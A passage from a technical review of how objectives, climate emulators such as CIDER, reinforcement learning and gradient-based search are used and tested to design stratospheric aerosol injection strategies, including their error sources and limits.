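The objective also had no term for the amount of sulfur used. When the optimizer gave priority to temperature, it put most or all of the injection at the equator and at 60°N and 60°S, the latitudes that need the most sulfur per degree of cooling. Removing the equator as an option cut sulfur dioxide use by about 3 million tonnes a year, and the resulting climate was not detectably worse. A person comparing the two strategies would probably choose the one with less sulfur.

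Existing strategies already manage temperature nearly as well as optimized ones, so the study gives little support to the argument that control should be delegated because only a sophisticated optimizer could find a good strategy. Moving γ from temperature towards rainfall changes which regions end up too warm or too cold, and no optimizer can determine whether that change is worth making.

### Why a controller can steer only a few outcomes

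A controller can hold only as many outcomes at their targets as it has independent settings. Even with enough settings, outcomes conflict if they respond to the same one, as global temperature and global rainfall do. Adding an injection site doesn't necessarily add an independent setting, because two sites at neighbouring latitudes have nearly the same effect.

The settings also limit each other. Aircraft can't remove aerosol, so a programme that concentrates the haze in one hemisphere or towards the poles has to increase the total amount. Lee and colleagues note that this limit becomes tighter at high injection rates. Injecting at the equator or nearer the poles could loosen it.

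Natural variability also limits the useful choices, because an operator gains nothing by choosing between two strategies that differ by less than the climate's own fluctuations over several decades. On this basis, Zhang, MacMartin and colleagues (2022) estimated in *How large is the design space for stratospheric aerosol geoengineering?* that there are about six to eight independent choices for 1–1.5°C of cooling. The result without the equator led Brody and colleagues to suspect that the real number is lower. It should be lower still with less cooling, because the differences between strategies shrink.

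Published simulations have tried to control up to three outcomes at a time. Brody and colleagues balanced five, but their result is still a prediction. Even a limit of eight outcomes would be very small compared with the roughly 200 countries, most of which care about both temperature and rainfall in more than one season. Kravitz and colleagues warn that even if a model could control 100 climate fields in 100 regions, that would not mean anyone could do so in reality.

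An objective for the whole planet has to rely on averages, and a controller can meet an average without achieving what people wanted. In one experiment in *Geoengineering as a design problem*, the controller adjusted sunlight separately over the Arctic and the Antarctic to hold Arctic temperature and the average latitude of rainfall at their targets. It met both targets, but in one of the two models, rain fell too far north in the northern winter and too far south in the northern summer, and an area north of the equator dried substantially. In that model the controller also had to increase sunlight over the Antarctic, which a reflective aerosol could not do.

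### Should anyone write the objective down?

Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, complain that researchers state geoengineering objectives "rather vaguely" and argue for defining them mathematically. There is a good political case for this as well as a technical one, because any injection schedule favours some regions over others, even if nobody has written down a preference. Publishing the objective lets outsiders see that preference and recalculate the schedule with their own weights.

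It can also identify promises that no programme could keep. A negotiator who had read Lee and colleagues would know not to promise that four injection sites could restore both global temperature and global rainfall to their old levels. Regions A and B could bargain over specific losses, and A might pay B to accept 0.80 instead of 0.68.

But a written objective exposes only the trade-offs between what people thought to include. Soldatenko and Yusupov's own example shows how much a precise objective can miss. In a very simple climate model, they looked for the smallest effort, measured by the square of the haze's reflectivity added up over time, that would return global temperature in 2100 to its 2020 level. The best solution does very little for decades and then adds haze exponentially. With very high emissions, their equations imply that the planet would be about 2.8°C warmer than in 2020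 by the mid-2080s, then cool back to the 2020 level by 2100. They point out this overheating, and a limit on temperature in the intervening years would prevent it. The problem is obvious in a model with one temperature, but a similar gap could be much harder to notice in an objective with thousands of grid cells.

Explicit weights also give regions a reason to exaggerate. If A claims that its best level is 1.4, equal weights produce a cooling of 1.0, which is what A actually wants. B can respond by claiming 0.2, which brings the result back to 0.8, but both claims are then poor guides to what the regions need.

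The objection from justice would apply even if everyone were honest. Suppose B is a poor region of herders and small farmers who emitted very little carbon dioxide. Its people might argue that they have a right not to lose their rains, that A caused the warming, or that nobody asked for their consent. None of these claims can be measured as temperature or rainfall. An engineer might try to include them in the objective by raising B's weight from 0.5 to 0.8, but people would then argue about whether the weight should be 0.85 rather than about what A owes B. A large enough gain for A can also justify any loss for B in a weighted sum.

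The sum would omit some harms. B may have few rain gauges, and nobody has a good measure of what people lose when they give up herding. An optimizer can make such harms worse without the sum showing any loss, just as the optimizer in Brody and colleagues' study used extra sulfur for almost no benefit.

A committee that set injection by judgement, without a written objective, would still be trading B's rain against A's heat, and B would find the trade harder to prove. Designers can also express some rights mathematically as constraints instead of weights. The rule that stops at 0.60 works this way, because it limits B's losses however much A would gain.

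Strict constraints also have drawbacks. In the example, stopping at 0.60 leaves A with four times the loss it would have at 0.80. In Ban-Weiss and Caldeira's model, even the haze designed to protect water left some latitudes with larger changes in water than they would have had without any aerosol. A rule against making any region's water supply worse might therefore have ruled out that haze. Constraints on temperature or rainfall also can't represent consent or responsibility for past emissions.

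Brody and colleagues observe that the best strategy depends on "who gets to decide what matters and what does not". This is a good reason to publish the objective, so that people in B can see whose preferences the programme follows, but not to let the objective settle every decision. If the people of B have a claim that no term in the objective represents, somebody must still be able to change the schedule, which is easier when an algorithm proposes injections than when it makes them automatically.

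## Fast emulators of climate models and where they fail

To compare injection strategies, an algorithm needs an estimate of the climate each one would produce. A full climate model run can take weeks of supercomputer time, according to Reflective's *About the Simulator*. If one run took two weeks, testing a thousand strategies one after another would take 38 years. An emulator produces a result in seconds or minutes, so the same search would take roughly an hour to a day.

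### CIDER, step by step

CIDER is the best-documented emulator for stratospheric aerosol injection. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) fitted it separately to two climate models, CESM2 and UKESM1, in *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration*. It is a dynamical emulator rather than a neural network, and consists of a few short equations whose constants have physical meanings, such as how quickly the aerosols disappear.

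The user gives CIDER a greenhouse gas pathway and the amount of sulfur dioxide injected over time at each of seven latitudes (the equator and 15°, 30° and 60° north and south). CIDER then works in four steps.

The first step turns sulfur into haze. The haze from one month's injection decays as:

g(t) = β e^(−(α + γq) t)

Here t is the time since the injection and q is the injection rate. β sets how much haze a tonne produces, and α sets how fast the haze disappears. γ makes the haze disappear faster when the injection rate is high, to account for the growth of larger droplets. CIDER adds up the haze remaining from every earlier month's injection to get the global aerosol optical depth.

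The second step turns the haze and the greenhouse gases into changes in global mean temperature. CIDER treats the ocean as infinitely deep, with heat slowly diffusing downwards. If the forcing changes once and then stays constant, the share of the final temperature response that has appeared after time t is:

1 − e^(t/τ) erfc(√(t/τ))

The function erfc falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and τ is a fitted time constant. About 57% of the response appears after one τ, 83% after ten and 94% after a hundred. Because of this long tail, a fit to only a few years of data would go wrong. Global rainfall follows an equation of the same form with its own constants.

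In the third step, CIDER scales one map for each injection latitude, showing how each degree of global cooling from that latitude spreads over the planet, and another for greenhouse warming. If injection at 30°N accounts for 0.4°C of global cooling, CIDER multiplies the 30°N map by 0.4. The fourth step adds the eight scaled maps. The output is a series of maps of temperature, rainfall and evaporation. An extra module estimates September Arctic sea ice from the temperatures.

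The constants and maps come from 35-year climate model runs in which injection at a single latitude jumps from zero to 12 million tonnes a year and stays there. The maps are averages over the last 20 years. Because the injection rate is constant, Farley and colleagues couldn't use these runs to measure how the effect per tonne changes with the rate. They fitted γ to other runs instead, in which injection gradually increases to hold a temperature target. The temperature emulator has 37 fitted numbers and eight maps in total.

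### How well CIDER matches the climate model

Farley and colleagues first tested CIDER on CESM2 runs that used the four-site controller and had been left out of the fitting. For a target of 1.0°C above preindustrial, the typical error was 0.075°C in global temperature and 0.01 mm a day in global rainfall. Both are smaller than CESM2's natural year-to-year variation of 0.12°C and 0.015 mm a day.

The errors were larger for other targets. CIDER produced 13% too little cooling for the 1.5°C target, which needs less sulfur, and 8% too much for the 0.5°C target, which needs more. CIDER assumes that temperature responds in proportion to the haze, and its training runs had cooled the planet by roughly one degree, so its error grows as the cooling gets further from one degree.

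In a harder test, Farley and colleagues gave CESM2 and CIDER identical injection rates for 2035–2075 and compared the results. The scenario has three actors who do not coordinate. The first injects at 60°N to cool the Arctic. The second injects at the equator and stops abruptly in 2053. The third starts late, at 30°S, to correct the temperature difference between the hemispheres. After the second actor stops, the other two slowly move to equal injections at 30°N and 30°S.

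Farley and colleagues show in graphs, without giving an overall error, that CIDER closely followed CESM2's global haze, global and Arctic temperatures and global rainfall, including the jump in temperature after 2053. The exception was the north-south temperature difference. CIDER got its shape right but left the north too warm and the south too cool throughout, which they attribute to ocean dynamics. The sudden 12-million-tonne injections in the training runs disturbed the Atlantic circulation in a way that a gradual programme does not, and CIDER's maps include that disturbance.

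This bias affects T1, the number the standard controller uses to divide sulfur between the hemispheres. A controller that relied on CIDER's estimate of T1 would put too much haze in the north, but one that measured T1 would correct the mistake.

With UKESM1, CIDER matched the temperature of the test run because two errors cancelled. It overestimated the haze and underestimated how strongly the climate responds to haze. Farley and colleagues found this only because they could check each step separately. They warn that the errors may not cancel in other scenarios, and that such cancellation would be harder to notice in a machine-learned emulator.

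### Emulators that learn from data

*Studying Climate Intervention Scenarios with Data Science Methods*, a Colorado State University dissertation (Connolly, 2025), uses a chain of four neural networks to predict next year's land temperatures. The first estimates the natural fluctuations from this year's temperature map, and the second adds the warming from carbon dioxide. The third predicts next year's haze from the current haze and the planned injections, and the fourth adds the resulting cooling.

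The training data came from six sets of CESM2 simulations. Connolly designed one of them, CRASSULA, specifically for training. It injects 1, 4, 8 or 16 million tonnes a year at one location for two years, then switches to another random location and rate. CRASSULA covers 1,784 simulated years, 72 fewer than planned because of repeated supercomputer failures. Its ocean temperatures do not respond to the haze, so it includes the fast response over land but not the slow response of the ocean.

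The emulator's global land temperatures were similar to those in the ARISE-SAI runs from 2035 to 2050, but its training data also included ARISE-SAI. The haze network began to drift after about 15 years because it uses each year's prediction as the starting point for the next. The network for natural fluctuations had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. It still did better than assuming that next year would repeat this one, and Connolly wanted only a plausible starting point from it.

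An early version of the fourth network learned to recognise whether a map came from CRASSULA or ARISE-SAI, which made it worse at generalising. A user who checked only its accuracy on familiar data might have missed the problem. Connolly redesigned the network to remove the clue to each map's source. Connolly presents the emulator as an aid for choosing which scenarios to simulate properly and writes that it is "not designed to replace Earth system models".

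*Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (Irvin, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces the largest dataset, ClimateSuite, which combines 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models. The paper describes it as the first machine-learning dataset to include SAI simulations, but those simulations cover a narrow range of conditions. The paper mentions 39 SAI experiments, while its detailed list has 16 scenarios, including two control runs without injection. Of the other 14, 13 come from CESM2 and one comes from UKESM1, and all use the same moderate emissions.

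Irvin and colleagues used ClimateSuite to train SPF, a network with 600 million parameters. Like an image generator, SPF starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a temperature or rainfall map, first for a decade, then for a year and then for a month. Users can generate a range of plausible climates by starting with different noise. A smaller version produces a century of monthly maps in under two minutes.

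SPF was tested on the UKESM1 injection scenario, which was withheld from training. Its root-mean-square error was 0.727 (the paper gives no unit), about 30% higher than its error of 0.561 for UKESM1 under ordinary emissions, but lower than the 0.883 of an older type of network. SPF was least accurate in the early years of the run, when a real programme would have the least experience to check it against. It also doesn't enforce conservation of energy or mass.

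SPF takes the haze as an input, whereas CIDER and Connolly's emulator calculate it from the injections. A programme using SPF to plan flights would need another model to predict the haze, and that model's errors would add to SPF's own.

Reflective's public simulator is simpler. Much like CIDER, it combines a basic emulator of global temperature with regional maps from climate models. A user chooses an emissions scenario, a start date and a temperature target, or enters injections by latitude and decade, and sees the result almost at once. Reflective describes the output as a way to understand trade-offs, "not as a prediction". The shaded uncertainty range comes from three variants of one climate model, so it leaves out disagreement between models and is probably too narrow.

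Reflective also plans machine-learning emulators of surface climate. They would be trained on existing simulations, possibly supplemented by observations, and would estimate their uncertainty from the spread between climate models. Later versions would predict outcomes such as crop yields and fire risk.

| Emulator | Training data | What it predicts | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Single-latitude and gradually increasing injections in CESM2 or UKESM1 | Maps of temperature, rainfall, evaporation and September sea ice | 0.075°C for the 1.0°C target; cooling 13% too small or 8% too large for the others |
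| Connolly's emulator | Six sets of CESM2 runs, including CRASSULA | Next year's land temperature | Negative R² for natural fluctuations; haze drifts after 15 years |
| SPF | ClimateSuite, ten climate models | Temperature and rainfall, given the haze | 0.727 with injection, 0.561 without |
| Reflective's simulator | Existing climate model runs | Regional climate by decade | No figure of its own; refers users to the CIDER work |
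| Reflective's planned emulators | Existing simulations, possibly observations | Surface climate, later crops and fires | None yet |

### Why injection is hard to learn from ordinary data

An emulator is most reliable for conditions similar to its training data. SAI would combine high greenhouse gas levels with a thick stratospheric haze that lasts for decades, and the historical record contains no such combination. The closest case is the two or three years after the Pinatubo eruption, a period too short for most of the ocean's response to develop.

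In standard scenarios of future emissions, pollutants tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same economy. An emulator trained on simulations of these scenarios can therefore learn the pollutants' combined effect very accurately without learning what each does alone.

Suppose warming equals a times the carbon dioxide level minus b times the sulfur level, and sulfur is always half of carbon dioxide in the training data. With a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, each unit of carbon dioxide produces a net warming of 0.8. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, the net warming is also 0.8, so both versions fit the data perfectly. If an injection programme then raises sulfur to 5 units while carbon dioxide is at 3, the first version predicts a warming of 1.0 and the second predicts a cooling of 0.4.

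In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they trained small neural networks to reproduce the global temperature of a simple climate model. A network trained on six standard scenarios overestimated how much sulfur cools the planet. When tested on G6sulfur, which combines high emissions with sulfur injection, it followed the temperature well until injection began. After that it predicted too little warming, so an operator who trusted it would inject too little sulfur.

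Womack and colleagues changed the training data instead of the network. They trained a network on an artificial emissions pathway, tested it on a range of scenarios, calculated how each year's emissions had contributed to the error, and adjusted the pathway. They repeated these steps many times. The resulting pathways did not resemble plausible futures, but their rapid swings helped the network separate the effects of different pollutants. A network trained on one such pathway outperformed a network trained on the six standard scenarios.

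Optimising the pathway for all the groups of scenarios at once gave the network a median R² between 0.96 and 1 for the injection scenarios and for others that isolate single causes of climate change. These are good scores, but the optimisation had used those scenarios as its targets. In some carbon-dioxide-only scenarios that it had not used, the method raised R² from −0.59 to 0.73. The optimised pathways also helped with a more complex climate model, although that test included only carbon dioxide.

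The sulfur result is more a stress test than a simulation of SAI, because the simple model treats all sulfur as short-lived pollution in the lower atmosphere. To imitate stratospheric injection, Womack and colleagues had to use far more sulfur than the original experiment specifies.

CIDER's training runs and CRASSULA both change the injection independently of greenhouse gases. This independence probably explains part of CIDER's success with the three uncoordinated actors. But all of CIDER's injection runs use the same moderate emissions scenario, so its accuracy under much higher emissions is unknown.

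### Two more tests outside the training range

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, asked whether an emulator trained at only one level of carbon dioxide could respond correctly to others. They used ACE, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere in six-hour steps, trained on 40 years of simulated weather with greenhouse gases fixed at 2010 levels. Extra carbon dioxide makes the atmosphere lose heat more slowly, which reduces global rainfall within about ten days, well before the ocean warms.

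ACE has no input for carbon dioxide, so Mahesh and colleagues connected it to a physics-based radiation code that calculated the extra heating. The standard version responded incorrectly. It uses information from the whole globe to calculate rainfall at each place, and its training data contained no examples of a small warming everywhere at once. They changed the network so that rainfall depended only on the air above and immediately around each place. With the same training data, the new version reproduced the size and direction of the global rainfall change, even with eight times as much carbon dioxide. The regional pattern was less accurate, and rainfall over land increased too little.

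This is encouraging, but each run lasted a month with the ocean temperature fixed, and none included aerosols. Both versions of ACE learned from the same data, so performing well on familiar weather does not guarantee that they will respond correctly to a new forcing.

In *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, Dong, Hurrell and Barnes (2026) trained a network to add local detail to coarse rainfall simulations, a technique called downscaling. They trained it on 750 years of detailed CESM1 simulations of the contiguous United States without SAI, then applied it to coarse CESM2 runs with and without SAI.

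For 1980–2004, the downscaled CESM2 rainfall differed from the detailed CESM1 simulation by less than 5% on average. Dong and colleagues first had to correct biases in the CESM2 data and blur it to a grid of about 4°, because a version trained on finer 1° data generalised poorly. For 2045–2069, the network's output suggests that SAI would nearly halve the average increase in rainfall on the wettest day of the year, with large regional differences. There is not yet a detailed CESM2 simulation to check that projection against, and the 5% figure applies to a historical climate without injection.

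### What emulators are good enough for

Emulators are already useful for comparing strategies that differ substantially. CIDER can show in seconds that injecting only at 60°N has very different effects from injecting at both 30°N and 30°S, and researchers can then run the interesting cases in a full model. CIDER is much less suitable for choosing between two nearly equal strategies, because it assumes that the effects of different injections add up. The error from that assumption was large compared with the gain that Brody and colleagues predicted from optimization. An algorithm that searches an emulator for the best strategy is especially vulnerable to such errors, since it may select a strategy because the emulator overestimates its benefits.

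An emulator could also supply the feedforward, which doesn't have to be very accurate. CIDER's errors of 8–13% in cooling are much smaller than the feedforward error that the original four-site controller overcame. Farley and colleagues in effect tried this when they used CIDER to choose the injections for the three actors and then ran them in CESM2 without feedback. But CIDER was trained on data from CESM2. The real climate could differ from CIDER by much more than CESM2 does, so the programme would still need feedback from measured temperatures.

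Testing a controller only in an emulator can also be misleading. CIDER calculates the average response and leaves out natural fluctuations unless the user adds them. A controller with high gains could perform very well in tests without these fluctuations and then overreact to the first El Niño. Adding fluctuations from a preindustrial simulation, as Farley and colleagues do, would expose much of this problem, but it assumes that injection does not change El Niño or other natural variability.

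None of these studies shows that an emulator is fit to run a deployment. Mahesh and colleagues propose a minimum standard for emulators that learn from weather records. Under it, developers would train the same design on output from a physics-based model and compare its response to new conditions with that model's before using the emulator to simulate climate change. An emulator used to control SAI would have to pass a harder test.

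One team could run a climate model as a stand-in for the real planet, and a second team could control that model using an emulator trained only on other models. Each year, the second team would receive temperature and haze measurements with realistic errors. The first team would introduce surprises, such as a large eruption, a rapid fall in industrial pollution or the loss of a satellite. The runs would need to last several decades and start from at least ten states of natural variability. Both teams would agree on the pass marks in advance, including limits on changes in rainfall and Atlantic circulation, which the controller doesn't target.

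The standard controller should be tested on the same runs, because an emulator that did no better than the controller's few lines of arithmetic would add complexity without a benefit. The test should also require the emulator to warn people when conditions leave its training range, early enough for them to take over. There seems to be no published test of this kind for SAI.

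## Reinforcement learning and gradient-based search for injection strategies

Comparing injection strategies with an emulator takes little computation, but the emulator doesn't choose which strategies to try. Reinforcement learning (RL) and gradient-based search can both do this. RL works by trial and error, while gradient-based search calculates which small change to a strategy would improve its score fastest, makes that change and repeats. Researchers have tested both for solar geoengineering, but only in simplified models.

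### The 2019 proposal

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, objected that earlier studies adjusted only a few numbers. They proposed having a neural network choose how much aerosol to inject in each of 73 latitude bands once a year. Ten possible amounts per band give 10⁷³ combinations, too many to compare one by one, so they planned to estimate the value of each band's choice separately and combine the estimates.

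One proposal for using reinforcement learning (RL) to find injection strategies was based on HadCM3, an older British climate model that takes about 15 hours to simulate a year on one processor. At that speed, a ten-year training episode would take about six days, and RL needs many episodes. The plan was therefore to train the policy (the rule that chooses an action based on the state of the climate) in a neural-network emulator of HadCM3, then check the result in HadCM3 itself or in other climate models.

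Their suggested reward for each year was:

r = −max [αP |ΔP| + αT |ΔT|], over all places on Earth

ΔP and ΔT are a place's departures from its preindustrial rainfall and temperature, and αP and αT are weights. The score depends entirely on the worst-affected place, so a policy could not improve it by making a small region worse off to improve the average. But the model's grid has 7,008 cells, and the worst cell in any one year will often be one that had unusual weather, so the policy would probably have learned partly from noise. Ten years is also too short for most of the ocean's response to occur.

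The paper presents no trained policy. Four years later, in the conference abstract *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections*, Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023) described a project that alternated between improving the emulator and training the policy. They announced a public dataset and code but gave no results, and no trained policy from the project seems to have appeared since.

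### A policy trained inside a climate model

In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly in a climate model, without an emulator. The model is simple enough to run for a thousand years. Its atmosphere is three-dimensional but coarse, with 32 by 64 grid cells, and its ocean is a "slab", a single layer that stores heat but has no currents and no deep water beneath it.

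The policy sets the aerosol concentration in seven latitude bins directly, rather than through injections. The aerosol neither moves nor grows. A cap on the concentration represents the diminishing returns of larger injections.

In the main task, carbon dioxide doubles instantly from 390 to 780 parts per million, which would warm the planet by 2.67°C over 30 years. The policy has to keep temperature and the balance of precipitation and evaporation at their present-day values. Every month it receives maps of the departures from those values and chooses seven new concentrations. The reward for the month is:

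r = −√[(DT / DT₀)² + (DW / DW₀)²]

DT is the absolute temperature error at each latitude, averaged over the Earth's area, and DW is the same measure for precipitation minus evaporation. DT₀ and DW₀ are the corresponding errors without geoengineering. A month scores 0 if both errors are zero and about −1.41 if they equal DT₀ and DW₀. The total score, R, is the sum of the 360 monthly scores in a 30-year episode.

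The network started with random choices and scored −400. Each month, the algorithm adjusted the network to make rewarding choices more likely. After each episode, it reset the climate to the same starting point. The best score was −99, after 34 episodes, or about 1,000 simulated years, and further training didn't improve it.

For comparison, Quan and colleagues tested amounts of aerosol that were the same everywhere and constant over time. The best of these scored −124. Choosing a single constant amount well therefore achieved most of the improvement over the random policy, and the trained policy reduced the remaining penalty by about 20%.

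In this task the policy kept total aerosol almost constant, so its advantage probably came mainly from where it put the aerosol. It placed more in the inner tropics and high latitudes. The policy did better than uniform aerosol on temperature and water at once, which Ban-Weiss and Caldeira had optimized separately in a similar set-up.

The uniform baseline is a weak comparison. Quan and colleagues did not test their policy against the standard feedback controller, and a fixed pattern with more aerosol at some latitudes might have performed nearly as well. They evaluated the policy on the same sudden doubling of carbon dioxide used in training, so the study doesn't show how it would handle other emissions. They present the study as a proof of concept, and it does show that RL can find a stable and physically sensible strategy in a practical number of runs.

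### What the reward encouraged

A policy rewarded for keeping the climate close to a fixed state can raise its score by cancelling natural fluctuations. Quan and colleagues anticipated this and based the reward on five-year averages. In the main task, the policy still scored slightly better than a simulation of the present-day climate with no added carbon dioxide or geoengineering. The researchers conclude that the policy slightly suppressed natural variability, but part of the small difference could be chance, because each score comes from a single 30-year run.

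The effect might be larger in a full climate model. A slab ocean cannot produce El Niño, the largest year-to-year fluctuation, so the policy could not have suppressed it. Because the score uses five-year averages, a policy could also make short fluctuations larger with little effect on its score. A designer who wanted to preserve natural variability would have to measure it separately and penalise both increases and decreases.

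The reward also penalises a degree too cold as much as a degree too warm. The trained policies left the tropics too cold and the poles too warm, and Quan and colleagues suggest that the reward may have encouraged this. For example, if a programme could only cool every place by the same amount, each extra 0.1°C of cooling would improve the score wherever it is still too warm and worsen it wherever it is already too cold. The average absolute error would therefore be smallest when half of the Earth's area is too warm and half is too cold, however large the errors are.

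The area between 30°N and 30°S covers half of the Earth's surface, while the two polar regions beyond 60° cover only 13%. In this example, an Arctic 5°C too warm would lead to no more cooling than one 0.5°C too warm. Squaring the errors would give larger errors more influence.

Opposite errors at the same latitude cancel completely because the reward averages around each circle of latitude before taking the absolute value. If India became drier and the Sahara became wetter by the same total amount, the reward could stay the same. The policy receives maps that would show the difference, but acting on it would not increase the reward.

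Two other tasks started geoengineering only after the planet had warmed by a further 1.5°C, about five years after the doubling. When the goal was to restore the whole present-day climate, the policy began with almost 50% more aerosol than it needed later, then reduced it over ten years. Quan and colleagues explain this with a one-number model of the planet:

C dT/dt = S(1 − α) − (a + bT) + F

C is the planet's heat capacity, T its temperature, S the incoming sunlight, α the share reflected, a + bT the heat radiated to space and F the greenhouse forcing. If the planet has already warmed, reflecting just enough sunlight to cancel F lowers T only slowly because of C. Every month above the target lowers the score, so a temporary excess of aerosol gives a higher score.

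The policy started rapidly, which the reward did not penalise. A cautious programme would instead start small and watch for side effects. Quan and colleagues warn that increasing the aerosol quickly while also testing it would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Smith (2024) also points out that the necessary aircraft do not exist and recommends assuming that it would take roughly two decades to develop them and build a fleet.

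*Kicking the Can Down the Road* shows how to avoid abrupt cooling when deployment starts late. Brody and colleagues compared runs of the standard controller starting in 2035 and 2045, both with a target of 1.37°C above preindustrial. In the delayed runs, they lowered the target gradually over the first years, so the controller was never set to remove all the excess warming at once.

The delayed start still required about 20% more sulfur dioxide in the last decade of the simulations, even though surface temperatures had converged, because the planet had absorbed extra heat during the delay. This figure is approximate because the 2035 case is interpolated from two sets of runs with other targets. In the slab-ocean model, the late policy settled within ten years at about the same amount of aerosol as the policy that started on time, probably because that model has no deep ocean. Training a policy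 on the slab model could therefore build in too early a return to normal injection.

### Passing gradients through a climate model

In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, published in September 2026, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay used calculus instead of trial and error. A climate model is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. If programmers write it so that software can differentiate every operation, the software can apply the chain rule backwards from the final error to calculate how a slight change in each setting would change that error. One backward pass gives this gradient for all the settings, whereas testing them separately takes at least one extra run for each.

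They used JAX-GCM, an atmosphere model written this way. They warmed the ocean surface by 4°C everywhere, then searched for the cooling in five ocean bands, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° in each hemisphere, that would bring land temperatures back to normal. For each eight-day segment, the optimizer minimised:

L = (average land error)² + 0.5 × (variance of the error across land) + 0.01 × (average squared cooling) + 0.1 × (average squared change since the last segment)

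The last two terms discourage large interventions and sudden changes. The optimizer adjusted the five amounts 15 times, applied the result and moved on to the next segment. Land temperatures approached the target within about ten weeks, and in the final year of the two-year runs the strategy removed 92.3% of the warming over land.

The segments are short because weather is chaotic. A tiny change grows exponentially, and so does the calculated gradient, until it no longer indicates which way to adjust anything. Dubey and colleagues checked the gradients by changing each band and rerunning the model. The correlation between the two methods was 0.91 for 7-day segments and 0.87 for 14-day segments, but only 0.49 for 28-day segments.

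The eight-day limit on gradients matters more for aerosols than for the problem in the study. The study includes no aerosols and sets ocean temperatures directly, which removes the slowest part of the system, so air over land responds within days or weeks. Real haze would take about a year to build up, and the ocean would respond over decades, so an eight-day gradient would capture almost none of the cooling. A smooth emulator of the average climate, such as CIDER, would be better suited to calculating gradients over decades, although its errors would then affect the search.

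The choice of objective changed the result considerably. In a second set of runs, the objective included only average land temperature, not its pattern. The resulting strategy concentrated the cooling at the equator and dried the tropical rain belt. It removed 93.2% of the average land warming, slightly more than the first strategy, so anyone comparing the two by that number alone would have chosen the one that did more damage to rainfall.

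The study also gives two reasons to doubt that more elaborate control is always better. Holding each band's cooling constant at its average worked as well as changing it every eight days, to within the scatter between runs. Splitting the five bands into 30 separately adjustable patches made the results worse, even though the optimizer could have reproduced the five-band solution by setting the patches in each band equal.

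The strategy was replayed unchanged in NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, and in LUCIE, a purely machine-learned emulator, to test whether it depended on JAX-GCM. The table gives the factor by which each strategy reduced the mean squared error over land, so 1 means no improvement. The comparison strategy cools all five bands by 4°C.

| Model | Temperature, learned | Temperature, uniform | Rainfall, learned | Rainfall, uniform |
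|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 25.3 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| NeuralGCM | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| LUCIE | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The learned strategy's benefit for rainfall was much smaller outside JAX-GCM. NeuralGCM is also not fully independent of JAX-GCM, which uses the same code for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere. LUCIE is more independent but less trustworthy here. When the ocean warms by 4°C, land in LUCIE warms by only 1.8°C, about half as much as in the other two models, so LUCIE's low scores may partly reflect its own errors.

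### How a search exploits errors in a model

If an emulator evaluates 1,000 equally good strategies, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, the best-looking strategy will typically appear about 0.3°C better than average purely because of error. Searching more strategies tends to make this error larger. Gradient-based search can be worse still, because it moves directly towards strategies the emulator overestimates.

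Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used gradients to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts in GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, to make the forecasts match what had happened. Across 732 forecasts, the error after ten days fell by an average of 86%. When they put the adjusted starting conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21%. Much of the adjustment apparently compensated for GraphCast's own errors rather than making the starting conditions more accurate.

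Vonich and Hakim (2026) then added the second model to the search in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. The optimizer could change the starting conditions only if the change improved the forecasts of both models. Otherwise it could change only GraphCast's internal weights. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%.

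A search for injection strategies could accept a change only if it improved the simulated results in two climate models. Researchers would then need a third model for the final test, because the second would no longer be independent of the search. These tests would still miss errors common to all three models, such as a simplification of how droplets grow.

Better emulators would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that, if policies can vary continuously, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality rates every policy the same. These reversals occur even among policies that are close to the best.

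Such mistakes can be trivial, so they also calculate how far ahead a policy can plan before a serious one becomes possible:

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

H is the planning horizon in steps, δ is the model's largest error in predicting next-state probabilities, and ε is the largest mistake the designer will tolerate, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With yearly steps, a δ of 1% and an ε of one year's maximum reward, H is 11 years. Extending H to 101 years requires a model 100 times as accurate. This is a worst-case guarantee for systems with finitely many states, so it can't be used to predict how badly any particular climate policy would fail, but it suggests why planning over a century requires such an accurate model.

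Robotics and other areas of RL have practical defences. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes methods that penalise a policy for entering conditions where the learned model is uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends short simulated runs that begin from real states, fresh real data and an independent physical evaluation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares the reward the model predicted with the reward the policy received on a simulated swinging pendulum.

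These defences work best when real experience can be gathered quickly. A robot can repeat a movement hundreds of times in a day, while an injection programme might take a decade to show whether a predicted change in regional rainfall was correct. Before deployment, a full climate model has to stand in for reality in the comparison, as Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed. Past observations are only a partial substitute, because an emulator can match them without representing their cause. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) reports that most of eight emulators simulated cooling in the stratosphere over recent decades, as observed, although nothing in their inputs could have caused it. A search for injection strategies could rely on a false relationship of this kind.

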